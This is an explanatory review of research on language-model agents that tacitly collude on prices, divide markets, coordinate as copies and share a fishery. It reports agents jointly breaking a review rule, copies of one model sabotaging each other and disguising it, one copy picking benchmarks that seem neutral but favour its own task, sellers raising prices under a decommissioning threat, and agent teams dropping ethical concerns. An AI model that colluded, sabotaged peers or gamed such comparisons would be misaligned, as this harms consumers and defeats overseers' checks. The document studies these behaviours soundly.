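Researchers who build their own market can choose each seller's instructions and memory and read its notes, which the German price data did not allow. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The language models reached prices well above the competitive level in runs of 300 rounds, while the Q-learners took about 850,000 rounds to settle. Several later experiments borrow the design.

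In each round, a seller received its production cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits over the last 100 rounds. It also received two notes it had written the round before, one with plans for what to try next and one with insights about the market. It then explained its reasoning, rewrote the notes and chose a price. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and it could not send messages.

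When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs if it kept its two notes between rounds, but in only 6 of 12 if the researchers erased them after every round.

### How much the wording matters

Every seller's main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, and the researchers varied only a few sentences after it, none of which mentioned coordination. One version told the seller not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller who undercuts a competitor usually sells more.

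Over 21 runs with each version, both groups charged more than the competitive price of 1.47. The group with the profitability version charged much more than the other, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price, and its profits came close to the monopoly level. The other group charged 1.69 on average, and its profits correspond to a collusion index of about 0.55.

When the researchers asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, agents given either version of the prompt said yes every time. The reminder about undercutting therefore added no new information, and the wording probably changed what the agents focused on. A firm could easily write the more collusive version in good faith.

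The researchers also tried telling sellers that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Less patient sellers should compete harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and sellers were 1.8 times as likely to express worry about price wars in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, makes a model think about it more. The instruction also didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit. A seller that values next round's profit at 95% of this round's would satisfy it and still gain by keeping prices up.

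Stronger impatience did lower prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 longer or shorter horizons over which to maximise profit. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, a mixed pair charged 10% more, and two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price. As with the Q-learners, prices depended on the sellers' patience, which fits a strategic equilibrium better than a single shared aim.

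High prices also occur with a newer model than GPT-4 and with another form of demand. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of 1.79, with profits a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that sellers with a prompt of this kind keep prices high even when the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer.

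### Whether fear of price wars keeps prices high

The GPT-4 sellers sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, and those with the profitability version wrote it more often. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with the price it sets. To test the connection, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of their 42 runs, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had it set that round's price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price averaged 0.039 higher than the original, a modest effect given that the monopoly price is about 0.92 above cost.

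When the researchers erased the insights and inserted a plan to undercut the rival, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights might have changed the price by itself, but the drop shows that the plan's content matters. It is less clear how much of the high pricing that content explains, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the sellers' plans mention a price war.

The sellers' actual reactions to price cuts were mild. In the more collusive group, a seller lowered its price by about a tenth of its rival's cut, and about half of that reduction carried over from each round to the next. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.60 for a single round. Under the demand formula, the cut earns that seller about 0.037 in extra profit. If the rival reacts as the average seller did, it lowers its price by 0.02 and then drifts back, which costs the first seller about 0.021 in total,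 so the cut is still profitable. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues responded to a cut of the same size by lowering their own price by more than 0.20.

These sellers may therefore have been trying to avoid price wars when their rivals would barely have responded to a price cut. However, an average over ordinary rounds could hide a stronger reaction to large cuts. Testing this would require forcing a seller to cut its price sharply.

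### Dividing a market between two goods

Sellers can also avoid competing by each leaving one product to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms decide how much to produce of goods A and B in each of 50 rounds. If the firms together make $Q$ units of a good, its price is

$$P=100-\frac{Q}{2}$$

One firm can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs.

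Without cooperation, each firm makes about 47 units of the good it can produce more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, both goods sell for 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm could then earn another 200 in a single round by moving back into its rival's market, so keeping the market divided requires both to pass up that gain.

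Lin and colleagues tested six models, each paired with a copy of itself, and many pairs divided the market. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, only one firm ended up producing each good. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, fell to 73% of its level without cooperation. The perfect division described above would lower it to 67%. Lin and colleagues report that firms never returned to a market they had left, and infer that the firms expected retaliation. But they also quote a Claude 3.7 Sonnet firm that was considering a return.

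The prompt may have contributed to this result. In it, firms were told that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if this raised profit, especially when costs were high. Some specialisation is also natural when costs differ. But the firms also divided the market in a run with costs of 49 and 50, which is harder to explain by cost differences because neither firm had much of an advantage.

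### Sellers that can send messages

Sellers that can message each other can collude explicitly, but they may not profit from it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 30 rounds of trading in an unnamed metal between five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each lot was worth \$80 to a seller and \$100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was \$90. Sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. When a bid met or exceeded an asking price, the lot sold at the midpoint of the two.

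Sellers that could message one another asked higher prices and showed more signs of coordination in their reasoning. Their average trade price was \$90.52, compared with \$87.71 for sellers without messages, but their total profit was \$451, compared with \$613. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so messages may not have reduced profits, but they clearly did not produce a successful cartel. Unlike the customers in most pricing experiments, which are simulated by a formula, these buyers could refuse to pay and wait.

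A threatening message from the chief executive had a larger effect. Sellers were told that management was scoring the average price of their trades and would decommission any seller that failed to maintain healthy margins. The average trade price rose to \$96.26, and total profit was \$378. Obedience explains this at least as well as collusion, since the message rewarded high prices and the sellers charged them even though they lost sales. A warning about regulatory monitoring lowered the average price to \$86.24 when used alone, but the average was \$96.16 when the prompt included both messages.

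Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight sellers had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the sellers had explicitly agreed on price floors. Fish and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which models that could communicate also colluded.

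When the researchers removed all direct channels, the sellers still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weaker evidence, because competing sellers with identical products and costs also end up charging the same price. The strength of the evidence depends on how far that price is above cost.

Agents built on one model may also choose the same number without reacting to each other. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branches the same name. This similarity can destroy cooperation. When agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and sharply reduced their rewards.

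### Markets that mix models

Lee examined what happens when rival firms buy their software from different suppliers by running the four-seller market with four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profitability prompt. Lee tested eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured outcomes over the last 50 rounds. A run counted as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

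| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
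| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The all-Claude markets captured 79% of the monopoly rent, the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn, and the all-Gemini markets captured 72%. The all-DeepSeek markets captured 24% on average, but half of the runs ended near the competitive price and half at prices between 1.6 and 2.2.

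Sellers in the all-GPT markets captured none of the rent because they overpriced, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and many customers stopped buying. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to their rivals, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last.

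Similarly, in four of the all-Gemini runs, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A group pursuing its joint profit would have lowered its prices, so these runs are evidence of convergence on a shared starting point rather than a shared aim.

Mixing models did not in general reduce collusion. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets with one seller of each model were clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Among the two-model markets, including Gemini seemed to raise the index, and including Claude but not Gemini seemed to lower it, but none of these effects is statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT much more clearly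 reduced stability. Only 11 of 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of 120 without one.

Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and its price also settled at a higher level than the others'. But it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with either. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each Gemini seller 19.6% of the customers and a profit of 0.167, and each DeepSeek seller 25.0% and a profit of 0.197. The DeepSeek sellers benefit from Gemini's high price and take some of its customers by charging six cents less.

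Economists find the same pattern in models of price leadership, where the firm that keeps its price high loses sales to its followers. Fish and colleagues also found it when two GPT-4 sellers competed. The seller given the profitability version of the prompt charged more than the seller given the undercutting version but earned less.

The gap lasts because Gemini rarely responds to it. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round 22% of the time. If both Gemini sellers had matched the price of 1.79, each would have earned 0.178 instead of 0.167. Inertia is a better explanation for this lost profit than sacrifice for the group, because the Gemini sellers still earned much more than the competitive profit of 0.0815 and had largely stopped changing their prices for any reason.

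Some other differences between sellers weaken collusion more reliably. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two patient sellers less market data, prices were only 7% above the competitive level, compared with 22% when both had the same data. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. With three patient sellers, prices rose to 36% above the competitive level, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Economists have long expected tacit collusion to weaken as the number of sellers grows, but this may be less relevant where sellers can talk to each other.

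### Prohibition and enforcement

If a few words can raise prices, a firm might hope to prevent collusion by forbidding it in the prompt. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether this works in an experimental companion to *Institutional AI*, using the two-good market of Lin and colleagues. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model and three mixed pairs, and ran each condition 90 times. One condition had no rule, and another included a written ban on collusion and market division in the prompt.

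In the third, a separate program watched the market for signs of division and issued public warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Such a system deters collusion when

$$pS\ge\Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught, $S$ is the expected penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding. With the costs and prices worked out above, dividing the market gains each firm 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in more than 56% of rounds.

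The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how concentrated production became compared with the non-cooperative outcome.

| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban had no reliable effect, and the average score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score for all six pairs. They worked mainly by changing which actions were profitable, which is consistent with sellers responding to their own incentives. But the monitoring program penalised much the same things that the score measures, so the sellers could have learned to avoid penalties while restricting output in some other way. Profits also fell, partly because of the fines.

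Mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs. Without a rule, mixed pairs had an average score of 3.22, and same-model pairs averaged 2.98. Like Lee's results, this suggests that sellers don't need identical models to avoid competing.

Bans on collusion sometimes have an effect. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion in their pricing market. The difference may be that when a seller makes only the good it produces most cheaply, this does not look much like collusion, so a model may not apply the ban to it.

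A test outside pricing suggests that models can react more to how a practice is described than to the practice itself. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered LLM players in two games a secret channel to one partner. Ten of twelve models accepted even though the offer called the channel unfair to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused that offer, but always accepted the same channel when the offer didn't mention unfairness.

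### How much of this is emergent

Lin and colleagues call the collusion in their market emergent, which is accurate in that nobody told the firms to divide the market. But the prompts in these experiments told sellers to maximise profit, and some also suggested a way to do it or gave them a private channel. These experiments therefore test instrumental convergence no better than the earlier ones did.

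Unlike Q-learners, the models had also been trained on text about markets, so they may already have learned that not undercutting rivals can raise profits. In Lee's experiment, Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases each, before any seller had seen a rival's price. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so interaction between sellers cannot explain all of the high pricing. The words "collude" or "collusion" later appeared in 23% of Gemini's notes, 21% of Claude's and 34% of DeepSeek's, which suggests that the models often recognised the situation as one involving collusion.

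Fish and colleagues think court cases and academic papers about collusion, including their own, plausibly influence how models set prices. Lin and colleagues chose a less familiar market partly to avoid this problem, but a model could still apply the general idea of dividing a market. If several sellers learned the same lesson in training, their similar prices are correlated behaviour, even if they harm customers.

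Lee also used cheap models with little or no reasoning, so the results are limited evidence about each company's models in general. GPT-5 nano produced markets that never settled, while GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort earned well above competitive profits in the two-seller market. The markets and prompts differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the GPT-5.2 result shows that at least one GPT model can sustain a profitable high price. Lee expects the ranking of models to change soon.

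Some results do depend on interaction between sellers. DeepSeek sellers captured 24% of the monopoly rent when they faced only one another and 87% when they shared a market with Gemini. The DeepSeek model and the instruction to maximise its own profit were the same in both cases, but Gemini's prices stopped falling sooner.

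## Experiments that separate a shared aim from a shared model

High prices alone rarely show whether sellers are cooperating or just running on similar models. A better test is to change the members, reward or task of a group that already acts together and see whether the joint behaviour continues. In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono made all three kinds of change to pairs of language-model agents that had learned to break a rule together.

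### A rule the agents could not follow

The game comes from earlier work by Shi and colleagues. In each episode, two agents each test a different piece of Python code and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange two rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rule, an agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, a record of every step the partner took. Logs are at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

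The reward gives agents an incentive to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is right. If both agents did their work correctly, each earns nothing when both reject, 10 when only one accepts, and 20 when both accept. Accepting adds 10 points to an agent's reward whatever the other does. A seller that keeps its price high gives up an immediate gain and needs its rivals to do the same. Each of these agents, by contrast, can earn more by breaking the rule alone, so separate incentives are enough to explain how the behaviour starts.

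Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept. After a pair's second collusive episode, Cahyono saved everything the two agents could read, then resumed from that history many times, changing one thing each time. The experiment used 15 pairs for each of three models, and both agents in a pair initially ran on the same model. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive.

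| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
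| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded.

### After the reward stops

The reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to keep it going. Agents that weren't told the reward had ended might have assumed they were still earning points, but most pairs that were told also continued. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn" and then accepted.

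The penalty results are weaker evidence than they look. A 10-point penalty only cancels the 10 points for correctly accepting good work, and rejecting good work also earns nothing, so the agents had little to gain by changing their behavior. The notice also worked much better when five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of testing code. Those pairs colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after the notice.

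Cahyono tested whether the agents were only repeating their past behavior by taking histories from before the collusion began, which consisted mostly of rejections, and changing the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. Of the first 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances, so the agents were not blindly copying their past. But in this test the agents got a new rule, whereas the notice about the reward said that the old rule still applied. An agent might drop a habit when it gets a new instruction and keep it otherwise, so some inertia remains possible.

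The agents stopped accepting bad work once they could check it properly. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faults in one agent's code, the colluding partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They had been using summaries to get around an impossible rule, and they did not appear attached to letting each other's work through.

### Replacing a partner

In the replacement test, a fresh copy of the model replaced one agent and kept its name. With the reward off, the remaining agent still accepted 73% of the time in GPT-6-Luna, 99% in DeepSeek and 56% in Gemini. The newcomers never accepted, so no pair colluded. The habit of accepting persisted without the reward, but it was held in each agent's memory rather than shared by the pair.

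An agent in a joint scheme should care whether its partner knows about the scheme. When the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents were told in a notice that their partners were new and remembered nothing, they accepted 106 of 146 pieces of work, compared with 107 of 146 without the notice. They did not mention the change in any of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts.

With the reward still on, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs that kept one experienced agent. It formed that quickly in 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so keeping an experienced agent could not raise the rate.

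With GPT-6-Luna, experienced agents accepted 75% of the time and newcomers 40%. If they decided independently, both would accept in about 30% of episodes, close to the actual 33%. The experienced agent may still have recruited the newcomer, but recruitment isn't needed to explain the result. Only Gemini newcomers were clearly more willing to accept when paired with an experienced agent than with another newcomer. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion probably returned sooner mainly because one of the two agents already tended to accept.

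Cahyono also brought in newcomers from a different model, and collusion formed again in 69 of 90 runs. The reward was on in all of these runs, which gave the newcomers their own reason to accept and makes the result weaker evidence for a group tendency. The newcomer's model also affected the result. When the experienced agent was GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer and in 6 of 15 with a Gemini newcomer.

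### What the agents remembered

Wiping both agents' memories always ended the collusion, but deleting only part of them often did not. Without their past messages to each other, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding, but Gemini pairs still colluded in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek pairs in 100%. Gemini pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work continued in 96% of episodes, perhaps because they had restated the agreement elsewhere in their notes, compared with 22% for pairs in which one agent had quietly relaxed the rule.

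In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, the agents could read only their last five episodes. After the reward stopped, they colluded in 24% of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that, when no rewarded episode was left in memory. Pairs with full memories colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. This suggests that the memory of being rewarded sustained collusion, and that the pair's continued cooperation could not sustain it alone. But the five-episode memories also contained more and more rejections, which may have made collusion end sooner.

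The most direct tests of loyalty used GPT-6-Luna with the reward on. An auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly said no. Colluding agents accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in these episodes, then told the auditor the truth all 60 times. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for acceptance as a favour, they accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. Models have probably learned in training not to lie to auditors, so their honesty does not rule out a shared aim. But if the agents had a general aim of helping their partners, we would expect the collusion to spread to new kinds of misconduct, and it did not.

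Cahyono also tried the replacement test with GPT-6-Luna sellers in the two-seller pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues, but learned little because new sellers opened near the highest price customers would pay, above the monopoly price. Replacing a seller therefore ended the collusive pricing by raising prices further, not by restoring competition.

### Why Q-learners lose their collusion

Q-learning programs respond to a new partner in almost the opposite way. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of pricing programs, switched off learning and matched them with programs they had not trained with. On average, prices fell to the competitive level. In a larger version of this test, with 1,024 trained pairs and 2,000 random matches, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a collusion index computed from prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

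Pairing only strangers that had settled on the same price with their original partners did not help, and the index was still 0.14. A program's learned responses had restored the high price only in combination with those of its original partner.

These programs also earned much less than they could have. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible plan against each program's trained partner would have earned 17.5% more on average. Calvano and colleagues reported a shortfall of only 0.2% because they considered one price change at a time rather than a whole plan of changes. The programs may have stopped exploring before they found the better plan, which is a simpler explanation than that they sacrificed profit for the pair. In five pairs trained until their behaviour had fully settled, the gap was 10.4%.

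Eschenbaum and colleagues made the collusion survive a change of partner by letting each program see only its own last price. With so little information, each program had to learn a simpler rule, which worked with new partners in markets where collusion had formed at all. Cahyono's agents had also learned a simple rule that applies to any partner, which is that a summary is good enough evidence. The difference between the agents may therefore come partly from what they learned rather than how they learn. The tasks also differ, because an agent needs others to keep a market's price high but can accept a summary by itself.

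### Copies that make the same choices

Agents can also match each other's choices without having learned anything together. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions with several acceptable answers and compared them with people. They measured coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If seven out of ten choose one answer and three choose another, this is

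$$\frac{7\times 6+3\times 2}{10\times 9}\approx 0.53$$

The models matched one another more often than people did when told just to pick an answer, but their advantage shrank when the instruction was to coordinate. Much of their agreement therefore did not depend on the models trying to agree. Models from the same family agreed even more often. Longer reasoning did not clearly help, and it sometimes ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option on the list.

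Anthropic also found that agents made similar choices in open-ended work. Of 30 agents, 18 gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Such similarity can strain a shared system, as when agents flooded a job queue with requests, but it does not require a common purpose.

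### Copies with conflicting tasks

The clearest example of agents with the same model but different aims is an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible tasks. Each copy had to convert the same program to a different programming language and started with no information about the others. The copies had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each of several Claude models.

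With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes disguising what they were doing. Their identical weights did not make them allies, because they had learned the same ways of pursuing a task and their tasks conflicted.

How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three copies accepted. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others or did not end. Mythos-class copies often locked out the others before making peace, so more capable models were not always gentler. Each episode started afresh, so the differences must come from the models themselves, not from a history the copies shared.

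In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies agreed to compare the program's speed in each language and let the winner take over. The copy working in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing copies then gave up the tasks their users had assigned them. This is the closest any of these experiments came to members sacrificing their own objectives for a joint arrangement. But the three tasks could not all succeed, and a model trained to be cooperative might concede to any reasonable opponent. The arrangement also settled a dispute without gaining the group any resources.

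### Measuring coordination with information

All these tests require an experimenter to intervene. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for coordination in the record of what agents do. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reveals about another. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) divides the information that two agents' actions provide about an outcome into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one agent, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information appears only when you look at both together.

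For example, suppose two agents each fly a red or blue flag. The colours change at random every round, but the flags either always match or never match. Seeing one flag doesn't help you predict whether they will match next round, but seeing both lets you predict it with certainty, which is one bit of synergy. If instead both agents fly the same colour every round and never change it, you can predict next round's colour from either flag alone, so the information is redundant.

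One of Riedl's tests compares how well the state of the whole group predicts its own future with how well the individual agents do:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the state of the group in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ does, and $I$ is mutual information. The first pair of agents scores $1-0=1$ if the group's state is whether the flags match, and the second pair scores $1-2=-1$ if the state is the flags' colour. A positive score therefore indicates synergy, and agents that only copy one another score below zero.

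Riedl applied this to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they act alike, the game can be impossible to win. For example, two agents that always make identical guesses get an even total, so they can move from 46 to 44 but never reach a target of 45. They have to guess different numbers, such as 22 and 23.

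The 600 groups played under three sets of instructions. Some agents got only the rules of the game, some also got a made-up personality, and some got both a personality and advice to think about what the others might guess. Riedl found signs of synergy under all three. But on the score above, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, so this result depends on pooling weak evidence from many groups.

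The advice to think about others had a clearer effect. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only in groups given this advice, although three agents' guesses predicted it hardly any better than those of the best two. Agents in these groups also took on more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others, but the groups did not succeed significantly more often. Success was more likely when synergy and redundancy were both high, which suggests that a group needs both different contributions and a common direction.

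The method can distinguish agents that complement each other from agents that act alike, but it cannot show that a group has an aim of its own. Riedl notes that even very simple systems can produce synergy. In this study, every agent's prompt stated the common goal, and adding a sentence of advice changed how the agents coordinated. A low score does not rule out harm either, since identical programs that all hoard computing time would score low.

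### The same model alone and in an organisation

Giving one agent and a team of its copies the same job can also separate the effect of a group from that of its model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 tasks in which breaking ethical rules could improve business results. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client, such as a bank that wanted to grow. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

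With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business results and 0.48 lower on ethics, meaning how closely they followed Anthropic's published principles. Both scales ran from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but most of the ethics gap remained when the researchers left out refusals. Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals, giving those from teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and those from single agents 0.72.

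The researchers had given these teams roles and a common goal, so the teams were not loosely coupled. The transcripts suggest that ethical concerns got lost as the agents divided up the work. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections seldom considered whether the whole plan was harmful. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails. In the software teams, reviewers approved work without checking it against their own.

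Anderson cites this study to support the idea that a group can be less aligned than its members. The results fit that description, but they do not mean that the group acquired a new aim. The instructions included the business goal from the start, and the teams pursued it with fewer of the limits a single agent would have applied.

The gap also depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, teams scored only 0.05 below single agents on ethics in the consulting tasks, and the difference almost disappeared in the hospital task but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. With GPT-4.1, single agents already scored low, and Shen and colleagues found differences in only some scenarios. Replacing the model in every role removed much of the gap, which suggests that working in a group is not enough to create a harmful drive.

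## Experiments with shared resources that can run out

Experiments with shared resources that can run out test whether agents can jointly limit what they take when each could take more. Failure can be permanent, because a fishery that they empty does not refill, whereas sellers who fail to cooperate end up at the competitive price and can try again in the next round.

### A lake with five users

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, which is as many as it can support. Five users fish it once a month, and whatever they leave then doubles, up to the limit of 100. If each takes 10 tonnes, they leave 50, which doubles to 100, and they can go on like this indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month:

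| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Each user ends up with 32 tonnes, compared with 120 from a year of taking 10 a month.

When the lake is full, every tonne caught beyond the first 50 leaves it two tonnes short the next month. If all five users then share the cut needed to refill it, a user who took one extra tonne gains 1 tonne and gives up only 0.4, which is the usual temptation in a commons. But if the other four keep taking 10 tonnes each whatever happens, that user has to give up the full two tonnes, so a patient user does better by holding back. If the other four take 12 tonnes each, holding back achieves nothing, because the lake still runs out in the third month. Holding back therefore makes sense mainly for users who expect the others to do the same.

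Collusion requires agents to act as a group, and agents that deplete a shared resource have failed to do so. A single owner who wanted as much fish as possible would take 50 tonnes a month, or 600 over the year, while the five users who each took 12 tonnes a month caught only 160 in total before the lake was empty. An emptied lake is therefore evidence against a competent collective drive to gain resources. A preserved lake is compatible with such a drive, but five patient, self-interested users could also preserve it, much as self-interested sellers can keep prices at the monopoly level.

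### Reinforcement learners in a commons

The early experiments trained agents from scratch. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents on a map where apples grow back faster near other apples. At each step, an apple reappears with a probability of 10% if more than four others are nearby, 1% if one or two are, and zero if none are. Once agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent learned through a neural-network version of Q-learning and was rewarded only for the apples it collected itself. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the map for 25 steps, but firing it earned no direct reward.

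An agent with a small map to itself learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, the agents were clumsy for about the first 900 episodes, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to use the beam on their rivals, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

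The apples survived because the agents kept using a beam to knock one another off the map, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' harvesting was much less sustainable. By episode 3,000, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the others did, although the agents would have collected the most in total if seven of them had not used it. The healthy stock was a side effect of fighting, though somebody who saw only the stock might have attributed it to foresight.

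Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to just one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a territory, kept its apples growing and earned more than the others, who exhausted most of the rest of the map. On maps with walled areas with only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time. One agent can therefore accumulate resources while the group as a whole does badly.

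### Language models at the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had language models fish a lake under the same rules as the example above, in a simulation called GovSim. Each month, five agents running on the same model privately choose how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all five choices, and the agents discuss them freely before the next month. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts up to 12 months, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last the full 12 months.

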